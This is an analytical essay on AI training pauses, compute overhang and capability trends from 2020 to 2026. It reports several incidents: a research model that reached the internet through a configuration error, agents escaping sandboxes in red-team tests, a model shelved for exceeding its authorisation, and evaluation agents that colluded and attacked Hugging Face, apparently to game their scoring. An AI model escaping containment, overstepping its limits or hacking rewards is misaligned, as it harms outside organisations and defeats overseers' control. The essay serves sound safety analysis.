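OpenAI paused training of its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). During the 11-day pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that the agents found previously unknown software flaws that let them escape, move between systems and reach the live internet, and that OpenAI fixed the flaws before it resumed training. On 28 September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had also shelved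 the October release of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* says this was because the model didn't reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do.

| When in 2026 | Company | What it held back | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | About 4 months |
| August | OpenAI | Training that prepares models for release | 2 weeks |
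| August | Anthropic | Higher-risk training environments | Several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | 11 days |
| October | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Shelved |
| November to January | Anthropic | Start of training for its next model | At least 6 weeks |

Alfour was too pessimistic about warnings. Agents misbehaved in the real world before they could do catastrophic damage, and companies stopped work in response. But no two of these companies paused together for long. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's pause. When only one developer stops, the others keep advancing the frontier, so the field is delayed less than the paused company.

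The time also went mostly to security work, such as patching a sandbox (an isolated environment for running code). Security matters because a thief or an escaped agent could defeat any other safeguard, but in Christiano's argument, late months are so valuable because of alignment research.

### "An extra year or two"

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a misbehaving swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. He thought that if slowing down gained "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical capabilities, developers could use that time to reduce the risk greatly. He called this pacing, a term he linked to the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and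 said it did not mean halting training.

He proposed that companies give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree to limit the rate of unchecked progress, and that governments then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to giving evaluators this access. That doesn't delay anything, but a company can't trust a rival's promise to slow down unless somebody checks it.

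Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies endorsed a slower pace within nine hours. Elon Musk of xAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Altman supported Amodei, and Altman promised to let evaluators into OpenAI too. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Altman said that the need to pace the frontier had been a primary topic at OpenAI in recent weeks. His 2026 support for slowing down is consistent with his 2023 case for short timelines if the slowdown actually happens.

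ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* reported on 15 September that Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed to Meta's own delay of its Muse model. But a company that delays a model on its own can end the delay whenever it chooses.

Governments were less receptive than most of the companies. Trump refused a slowdown and said that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. On 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and these measures don't limit how fast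 a company may train. The Associated Press reported the same day, in *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*, that the president still had no intention of slowing AI development.

### Six weeks

Amodei (2026) went further on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Anthropic had decided to hold its next generation of models to a higher standard of alignment and security than it could then meet, so it delayed the start of pretraining, the long first stage of training, from November to January. He said no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making AI more capable, though it may use the model for safety work immediately. Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to wait 60 to 90 days.

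Anthropic had already mentioned the training delay in the prospectus it filed on 26 October, before selling shares to the public, although Lotz (2026) treated it as news in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or can confirm the new one, although a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The company also lists losing ground to competitors as a risk for investors. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion from the sale, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), so any future pause will put a lot of investors' money at stake.

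Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" when American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, considered it less significant. Lifland works at the AI Futures Project, whose model suggests that the delay puts off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Both can be right, because a six-week delay can use up much of Anthropic's lead while giving everyone else little extra time.

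The model's figure is so small because Anthropic continues its research with smaller experiments. Amodei acknowledges that these will make up some of the lost time, but by no means all. When pretraining begins in January, researchers can use what they learned in the meantime.

A waiting period slows progress more because it interrupts the process by which each model helps build the next. The table compares Lifland's estimates with the delays that people have asked for or predicted. The estimates are medians with wide ranges, and those for waiting periods assume that companies apply the waiting periods throughout the takeoff. Lifland also generously assumed that the legal requirement would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model.

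| Measure, goal or prediction | Delay |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week delay | 2 to 3 days |
| A 14-day wait | About 2 weeks to full automation of AI research, 4 weeks to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
| A 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months and 3.5 to 5 months |
| Christiano's guess if the risks look subtle | 3 to 6 months |
| Christiano's guess for a typical bad case | 1 to 2 years |
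| What Amodei hoped for in September | 1 to 2 years |
| What Lifland thinks would make the risk very small | Many years |

Only the legal requirement comes close to even Christiano's lower guess, and Congress hasn't passed it. But his guesses covered the whole approach to dangerous AI, and the companies may slow down again. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if security isn't good enough by January.

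The three training pauses with known lengths (OpenAI's two weeks and 11 days, and Anthropic's six weeks) add up to 67 days. If each day had delayed the whole field by a day, they would make up for the 20 lost months only if a late month were worth at least nine early ones. Lifland estimates that the true delay is much shorter, and he expects at most four weeks from the 14-day rule. Four weeks would be enough if a late month were worth 23 early ones, as Bostrom's assumptions imply. But that rate is too high here, because the 14-day rule leaves Anthropic free to keep improving its models by other means. If a late month were worth four early ones, four weeks would recover less than four of the 20 months.

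Calendar time alone may understate what Anthropic has done. A reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that the company is also moving many researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. UA.News reports that dozens have already moved and that more than 100 others will follow. A month is worth more if more researchers spend it on safety, and in Gan's model, moving compute to safety had a similar benefit without delaying anything.

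### Who could slow down for longer?

According to Amodei, being ahead helps a company pull others towards safer practices, but it also "accelerates the field". A company might justify scaling early on the grounds that speeding up now gives it influence over the pace later. Amodei's September essay is some evidence for this, since Altman matched its promise about evaluators almost at once. In thezvi's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, a critic replies that a company can also set an example from second place, and that Anthropic's example is still woefully inadequate. If the critic is right, Anthropic's lead has used up early time that its influence may never win back.

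OpenAI's latest proposal would tie the length of a slowdown to evidence of safety. In a statement on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman called for limits on how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, and said society could relax these limits as safety measures improve. A developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before its models passed each threshold, beginning with whether people can still monitor them. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. This rule could lead to a long pause if monitoring proved difficult, or to none if monitoring proved easy or companies set the standard too low. Lifland prefers to cap the compute that companies may use for AI research.

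OpenAI also said that its 11-day pause in September had come at a "real competitive cost" and that it makes major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals follow comparable standards. If pausing alone for 11 days put OpenAI at a disadvantage, a company is unlikely to pause alone for a year.

The lead over China limits how long American companies could slow down, even if they acted together. Amodei says the lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the United States couldn't wait the year or two he hoped for in September without losing it. He favours tighter restrictions on chip exports, which might lengthen the lead. He still thinks pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

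Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiate a mutual slowdown. If the talks failed and China was determined to race, he would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing. In September the two governments set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, but neither has agreed to slow down.

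## Did the spending of 2020 to 2026 use up the compute overhang?

Part of Altman's 2023 argument is that companies that scale early will have less spare computing power left when the takeoff begins. Six years of heavy spending have produced enough data to check this claim.

If scaling uses up the overhang, the largest training runs take a rising share of the world's AI chips. This can't continue indefinitely, because once a few developers use most of the chips, their compute can grow only as fast as factories make new ones. A developer that suddenly wants ten times as much compute then has to wait years for it.

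### The largest runs' share of the chips

Training GPT-3 in 2020 took about 3 × 10²³ calculations. Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶, and that the training compute of leading language models has grown about fivefold a year. By its count, the combined computing power of Nvidia's chips grew more slowly, about 2.3-fold a year from 2019.

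The table shows how large a training run would have been if every Nvidia chip in the world had worked on it for three months at 30 percent of top speed. OpenAI hasn't published a figure for GPT-4, so the GPT-4 column assumes three months on the 25,000 Nvidia A100 chips mentioned in Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* (2025). The last column assumes Nvidia's growth continued into mid-2025.

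| | GPT-3 (2020) | GPT-4 (2022) | Grok 4 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculations in the actual run | 3 × 10²³ | 2 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ |
| Calculations if every Nvidia chip had joined in | 2 × 10²⁶ | 1.6 × 10²⁷ | 1.4 × 10²⁸ |
| Share of Nvidia's chips the run needed | 0.2 percent | 1 percent | 4 percent |
| Room to scale up at once | 600-fold | 90-fold | 30-fold |

Between GPT-3 and Grok 4, the factor by which developers could have immediately scaled up training shrank about 20-fold. In that relative sense, early scaling used up much of the overhang. But the largest run anyone could have attempted grew about 70-fold over the same five years, because there were many more chips.

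These shares are rough because chip companies don't publish exact sales, and most of the estimates in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Nvidia also supplies only a little over 60 percent of the world's AI computing power, so Grok 4 probably needed closer to 2 percent of the total.

The computers used for training grew along with the training runs. GPT-4's 25,000 chips had the computing power of about 8,000 of Nvidia's later H100s. The largest AI data centre had the equivalent of 80,000 H100s in August 2024 and 300,000 in June 2025, and Epoch AI found that this maximum doubled every seven months. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, later reached about 700,000 and cost $35 billion. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the leading machines already used as much power as a medium-sized city. Epoch AI estimated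 that their cost doubled every 13 months and their performance every nine, so developers were spending more each year and getting more performance per dollar.

### The leading companies' share

A developer that wants a much larger run can first move its own chips from other work, and then outbid other people for theirs. OpenAI is the only leading developer that has disclosed its total capacity over several years. It had 0.2 gigawatts of data centres at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) converts this into about 100,000, 390,000 and 1.7 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold rise in two years. (An H100-equivalent is the top speed of one H100, so a chip that is twice as fast counts as two.)

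The world's stock of AI computing power grew almost as quickly as OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that about 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025, which puts OpenAI's share at about 11 percent. The same calculation, using Epoch AI's count of chips sold up to three months before each date, puts its share at about 8 percent at the end of 2024 and 10 percent at the end of 2023. The 2023 figure is too high because the count leaves out chips bought before 2022. Even so, OpenAI's share grew only slightly while its computing power grew 17-fold.

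The other four leading developers are Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta's AI lab and xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Together with OpenAI, they had about 6 million H100-equivalents, or a little under 40 percent of the total. The estimates for Google and Meta are especially uncertain because both companies also use their chips for tasks such as choosing which posts and ads people see.

Most of the developers' own chips aren't training the next big model either. OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving customers in 2025, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments instead of final training runs. A three-month run on all the chips OpenAI had at the end of 2025 would have been about eight times as large as Grok 4's, and one that also used everyone else's chips would have been about 75 times as large. That gap is larger than the one the table shows for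 mid-2025, partly because this count includes every maker's chips and another half-year of production, and partly because nobody has disclosed a larger run than Grok 4's.

Taking over other people's chips is expensive but possible. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built in Memphis, and part of its successor. Colossus 1 holds about 300,000 H100-equivalents, so this one contract gave Anthropic access to a larger cluster than the one that could have trained Grok 4.

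### Scaling brought more chips

OpenAI's share rose so little because the success of its products persuaded other companies to buy chips too. Nvidia sold about 32,000 H100s in the last quarter of 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 422,000 in the last quarter of 2023. Some of that increase was the usual growth in sales of a new chip. But the computing capacity that all chipmakers together added each quarter grew about sixfold in 2023, and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since, according to Epoch AI.

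Spending on chips and data centres also rose steeply, though more slowly than capacity. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's data-centre revenue was $15.0 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023, $47.5 billion in the next, $115.3 billion in the one after that, and $131.4 billion in the following three quarters. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies quadrupled between the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 and February 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) expected it to reach nearly $700 billion in 2026, though part of that pays for leases and power contracts that companies will use later. Axios also described a Jevons paradox, in which people use so much more of something when it gets cheaper that they spend more in total.

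Individual developers' budgets show the same thing on a smaller scale. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in all of 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. In that quarter Broadcom, which helps Google make its AI chips, shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than all the AI chips that Epoch AI counts as sold in 2022 and 2023 together.

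If Nvidia's data-centre revenue had stayed at $15 billion a year after ChatGPT came out, customers would have spent $30 billion over the next two years instead of $163 billion, so more than four fifths of the money was new. Some of that growth would surely have come without the race that ChatGPT started, since Epoch AI's older series for Nvidia alone shows a fairly steady rise since 2019, with no obvious break at ChatGPT's release. The boom may mainly have kept chip supply growing at a pace that was becoming too expensive for ordinary demand to sustain.

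Either way, the extra supply weakens the case for early scaling. In the earlier example based on Christiano's argument, a $10 billion decisive run left room for a tenfold surge in spending, and a $1 billion run 20 months later left room for a hundredfold one. If the scaling behind the $10 billion run also attracts enough investment in chips to raise the ceiling on spending from $100 billion to $1 trillion, the surge is hundredfold in both cases, and early scaling only brings the takeoff forward by 20 months.

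An advocate can reply that if most of the additional $900 billion has to pay for chips and power plants that nobody has built yet, spending will rise toward the new ceiling over several years. The extra supply does the most harm if the chips are already in data centres when the takeoff begins, because a developer can redirect those quickly.

### The dispute over Altman's chip plans

In February 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Altman was talking to investors, including the United Arab Emirates, about raising as much as $7 trillion to expand the supply of AI chips. The journalist Garrison Lovely objected the next day that the plan contradicted Altman's reasoning of a year earlier. If the first human-level AI needs nearly all the compute anyone can gather, a shortage of chips will limit how fast its developers can improve on it. A much larger supply of chips would remove that limit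 but would not help people understand the systems they were building.

Lovely didn't expect Altman to raise the money, and Epoch AI reports that investors and chipmakers reacted with disbelief. But Lovely later wrote that the criticism had held up, because OpenAI signed compute deals worth up to $1.5 trillion in 2025.

In the online discussion, one defender argued that the plan made a slow takeoff more likely. This defender doubted that there is a sharp threshold at which AI becomes transformative. Without one, AI just short of AGI would already be worth trillions of dollars, and people would be using it to protect their computers and explore new technologies, so the first AGI would have few easy advantages left. More chips would speed up the whole process without creating a jump, and the defender wanted to push every technology forward early so that none could form an overhang.

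A critic answered that the absence of a sharp threshold doesn't show whether extra chips make the takeoff faster or slower. The critic argued that speeding up everything can't slow the takeoff, because if the next century's technical progress happened overnight, powerful AI would arrive tomorrow and the takeoff would last a day. The critic also argued that delay alone doesn't cause a jump, because if everyone hibernated for 20 years and then carried on where they had left off, the takeoff would be no faster than if they had stayed awake.

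According to the critic, someone who wants an early but slow takeoff has to identify the bottleneck that will hold it back and speed up everything else. Most people who share Altman's 2023 view think the bottleneck is the number of chips, which his plan would have increased. The defender admitted to perhaps getting carried away with the idea of an overhang in everything, but still thought Altman's efforts would probably add little to what would have happened anyway.

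Another defender, who works on AI chips, was more worried about idle chips than about the total number. Suppose investors ignored AI for 20 years while the price of compute halved every two and a half years. Chips that cost $7 trillion today would then cost about $27 billion, and someone could train a powerful system on them almost at once. If new chips instead go straight into AI data centres, developers use them as they arrive and can learn from failures along the way. This defender estimated that an AI worker might need $500,000 worth of chips. At that price, companies spending $900 billion a year on chips would add 1.8 million AI workers a year, a large number but not a sudden takeover of the economy.

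The second defender also expected new chips to be so specialised for today's models that they probably couldn't run a very different and more powerful system. The critic replied that new factories would make whatever sold best, including less specialised chips, and that competition would lower the price of other kinds of chips too.

The second defender was right that few of the chips would be idle, since demand for AI has exceeded the supply of compute throughout 2026. But developers can switch busy chips from serving customers to training, and could do the same after a pause. Specialisation has been a weak barrier so far. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and it was able to rent a data centre that xAI had built for its own models. But these models all have broadly similar designs, so this doesn't show what would happen with a very different kind of AI.

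The critic has the stronger argument about whether the plan would speed up or slow down the takeoff. The second defender agreed that it would make the takeoff faster, and claimed only that it needn't be fast enough to be dangerous. That is a reasonable defence of making more chips, but it abandons Altman's 2023 argument for short timelines, which was that they would make the takeoff slower.

### Shortages now, slower growth later

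Developers can't get as many chips as they want. In 2025 the main limits on chip production were high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, which joins the memory to the processor, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Hourly chip rental prices rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that demand for AI output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce it. Better memory and faster links between chips have helped the capacity to run AI agents grow 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold.

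Electricity and money are also getting tighter. The world's AI chips use tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI also projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake the cash their businesses bring in by the third quarter of 2026, so they would have to borrow or draw on savings. But Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that a lack of finance was unlikely to be the first thing to stop leading developers from growing.

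Forecasters disagree about when growth will slow and by how much. One forecast, based on lead times, assumes that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between planning a project and using it. Buying chips takes about half a year, building a data centre one to two years, and building a new chip factory four or five. On the recent trend, a developer would have a trillion-dollar cluster in about 2030, but longer lead times would delay this to about 2035. From September 2025, developers could still raise training compute fivefold a year for another year or two by moving a larger share of their chips to training.

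Longer training runs will also soon stop making up for slower chip growth. Runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year, which accounts for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI estimates that runs of more than about nine months aren't worthwhile, and that developers will reach that length around 2027, possibly as early as 2025 or as late as 2029. The forum post *Slowdown After 2028* predicts that training compute will grow three to four times more slowly after 2027 to 2029. Progress that took about six years after ChatGPT would then take 20 to 25 years.

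In other forecasts, supply keeps growing quickly for some time. AI 2027, a scenario that Kokotajlo and others published in 2025, includes a *Compute Forecast* in which the world's stock reaches 100 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027, about five times the number that companies had bought by the end of 2025. According to posts collected in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, Epoch AI expected no data centre to be much larger than SpaceX's Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it expected the record size to return to its trend.

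Early scaling was supposed to cause this kind of slowdown before the takeoff, so it matters a lot which comes first.

### How much would be left?

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* estimates that, if present trends continue, the largest models of 2030 will need 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025. If the world's stock of AI chips keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, training such a model would take about a third of them for three months. On that path, the room for a sudden increase would fall from 600-fold in 2020 to about threefold in 2030. The forecasts of slower growth suggest developers won't get that far by 2030.

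The leading companies are also slowly taking a larger share of the chips. In a May 2026 illustration, Epoch AI supposes that Anthropic and OpenAI together hold 20 percent of the world's compute and quadruple it every year while the total triples. They would hold 40 percent after two and a half years and about 80 percent after five. At that point, growing fourfold a year would require the world's capital spending on AI to more than double annually, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI makes the whole economy grow much faster.

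Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028, in the middle of this process. The two companies would then have a little over 40 percent of the world's chips. They could still roughly double their compute by taking over chips that others hold, and they could increase the size of a training run by much more if they moved their own chips to it from customers and experiments. So if he is right about the date, early scaling will have greatly reduced the potential for a sudden scale-up but not removed it.

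The total number of chips also limits how many copies of a powerful system can run once somebody has built one. Whatever one copy needs, the world's chips at the end of 2025 could run well over a hundred times as many copies as the chips of mid-2020 could. The spending of these years paid for most of that increase. It made a sudden leap in the size of training runs less likely, but it also left far more hardware for the first transformative system to run on.

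## Was progress gradual from 2020 to 2026, and was the time used?

Altman wanted AI to improve gradually so that people would have time to make it safe and get used to it. Six years of heavy spending provide some evidence on whether they got that time, how they used it, and how much sooner transformative AI now seems likely to arrive.

### A steady index with one step in it

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's scores on many benchmarks (standard tests) into one number, on a scale where Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. The table uses Epoch AI's scores for the leading models.

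| Leading models compared | Period | Scores | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2023 to June 2024 | 126.2 to 130.0 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 | June to December 2024 | 130.0 to 142.7 | 26 |
| o1 and GPT-5 | December 2024 to August 2025 | 142.7 to 150.0 | 11 |
| GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5 | August 2025 to June 2026 | 150.0 to 162.5 | 15 |

Apart from the second half of 2024, the rise looks fairly even. Between o1 and Fable 5, no new leader beat the previous one by more than about three points.

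The burst in 2024 came with reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem step by step before answering. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of progress and checked how well each predicted later models. On three of the measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as steep.

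The fourth measure, a set of unusual machine-learning problems called WeirdML, showed no acceleration. Models get only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools. The three measures on which progress sped up consist mostly of mathematics and programming, where computers can check the answers, so developers can train models by trial and error. Progress in other kinds of work may have been slower.

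The change could be abrupt for a single developer. DeepSeek-V3 scored 133 in December 2024. Twenty-five days later, R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built on it, scored 140. The leading models usually take about half a year to gain that much.

This looks like a software overhang. Developers had known about chain-of-thought prompting for years, but the gain came when they learned to train models for it. Years of spending on larger training runs hadn't removed the overhang, and may even have made the step bigger, because developers already had plenty of chips to move to the new kind of training. One analysis from early 2026 predicted that progress would slow again once this training took up a large part of developers' budgets, since it could then grow only as fast as the budgets did.

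### How a steady index can hide a jump

Even when the index rises steadily, a particular ability can appear very quickly. Indexes of this kind assume that a model's chance of solving a problem depends on the gap between its ability θ and the problem's difficulty b:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b))).

The number a describes how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. For a problem with a low a, the chance rises slowly over years, while for one with a high a it goes from almost zero to near certainty within months. The table assumes that ability rises by 14 points a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since September 2024.

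| Value of a | Rise in the index that takes success from 10 to 90 percent | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 points | 3 years |
| 0.25 | 18 points | 15 months |
| 0.5 | 9 points | 8 months |
| 1 | 4 points | 4 months |

Scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve, rose about this fast. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best score at its release in March 2026 was 0.5 percent, by Claude Opus 4.6. Claude Opus 5 reached 30 percent in July, and GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7 percent on 3 September. The index rose by 12 points between Opus 4.6 and Astra, from 155 to 167, so a curve with an a of about 0.5 passes through both scores. The same curve gives Opus 5 only 11 percent, so it's a rough description at best.

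(On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 percent with different supporting software, which used features OpenAI had designed to help its models manage long contexts. The Foundation treats 62.7 percent as the figure to compare with earlier models.)

The six months looked ordinary on the index, but people whose security depended on AI being unable to do this sort of task would have had little warning.

*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) describes a deeper problem, the lack of a good vertical axis. A benchmark can rank models, but nobody knows whether one more point always means the same improvement, as one more degree does on a thermometer. A small rise in score could reflect a large gain in capability, and a large rise could reflect a small one. So whether progress looks gradual depends partly on the choice of scale.

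### Longer and longer tasks

METR measures progress by how long a person would need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. That length was about three and a half minutes for GPT-4 in March 2023, one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, and about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. The doubling time was roughly 5.6 months between the first two models and under four months between the last two.

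*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of the time people need. It found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI, so raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. If that is right, the early doublings were easier, and progress has sped up by more than METR's plot suggests.

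The measurements have also become less precise as models improve. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The tests include few very long tasks, and researchers have often had to guess how long people would need to complete them.

Cotra's own forecasts are some evidence about whether the change was gradual enough to prepare for. On 14 January 2026 she predicted that the figure would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and she gave an 80 percent chance that it would stay under about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 came out three weeks later, and by early March she thought her forecasts were much too conservative. She had followed these trends closely for years and now works at METR.

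In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially, but models are weaker at tasks that need judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

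### Is the takeoff already under way?

METR studied Anthropic's training data, compute and unreleased models from 12 August to 29 October. It concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80 percent of the speed-up to AI helping with the research, and was sure that faster growth in compute hadn't caused it.

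That finding is bad news for the argument from compute overhang, because buying chips early doesn't use up the software reserve.

Outsiders can't check most of the evidence, because Anthropic redacted what METR considered most useful. The public scores show something similar but weaker. Anthropic's best models gained about 13 points a year from Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 to Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, and about 22 a year from then to Fable 5. Much of this apparent speed-up comes from Fable 5 alone, since the second rate is only 16 if the period ends with Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days earlier.

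thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, makes the same point about public models, which can be read as a single step up at Mythos. Once METR's data on internal models are included, though, thezvi thinks the acceleration is clear. Anthropic's delay in releasing Mythos may have made the public's experience less gradual than the company's. Employees saw the intermediate versions and the rest of the world saw the step. Delaying a release for safety therefore has a cost under Altman's argument, since people can adapt only to systems they can see.

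OpenAI's figures are less dramatic. Its internal version of Epoch AI's index has risen 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). That is only slightly faster than the public trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* update in November estimated that its agents could complete 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models to customers.

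Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from such data that forecasters badly overestimate what AI can do outside tests. METR had estimated from its benchmark that Opus 4.6 could complete half of all 12-hour tasks. Eight months later, OpenAI's agents were completing half of the two-to-four-hour ones. Naam says the gap is growing. Similarly, Epoch AI gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work, and none met its standard for an employee.

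Naam's data are good evidence that AI hasn't yet taken over research, but weaker evidence about how quickly it might, because success rates on OpenAI's harder tasks rose from 13 to 35 percent in seven months.

### What people did with the time

Some safety work clearly happened because people could see capable systems. The British government set up its AI Safety Institute, now the AI Security Institute, in November 2023, a year after ChatGPT's release, and the United States announced its own institute at about the same time. At OpenAI, the weeks of work that staff recorded on safety and alignment rose 77 percent between January and September 2026. No other research area grew as much in absolute terms, and OpenAI says growth picked up significantly after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. Some of the extra people were new hires, and others moved from different projects.

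Christiano had expected companies to respond this way, but OpenAI's increase came late. If its safety effort had grown at that pace since 2023, it would have been more than six times as large by the time the agents got out.

Outside inspection has improved too, though inspectors still depend on the companies' goodwill. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, and the company has promised six METR staff nearly the same access as its own employees. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic can withdraw this access at its discretion, and that critics doubt METR can act as a check on a company whose cooperation it needs.

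Legislation has moved more slowly. New York's RAISE Act, which regulates developers of the most capable models, takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026). The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that European lawmakers postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. If AI research is fully automated in 2027 or 2028, as several forecasters now expect, some of the rules written in response to early chatbots will take effect only during the takeoff or after it.

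### The incidents of 2026

Altman also wanted people to encounter problems while the stakes were still low, and in 2026 they did. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July while taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents, supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unapproved board. About 700 joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation scored them.

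That is close to reward hacking, one of the failures Christiano had said researchers would learn about from more capable systems. It's hard to imagine hundreds of agents running on 2020 models organising a break-in. So at least one kind of warning came because companies had scaled up, and before the agents could do catastrophic damage.

The way people discovered the attack is less reassuring. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, but OpenAI didn't work out until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Anthropic was slower still, disclosing on 30 July that its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured evaluations that went back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. A company that takes months to notice what its agents have done can't react within days to a more serious incident.

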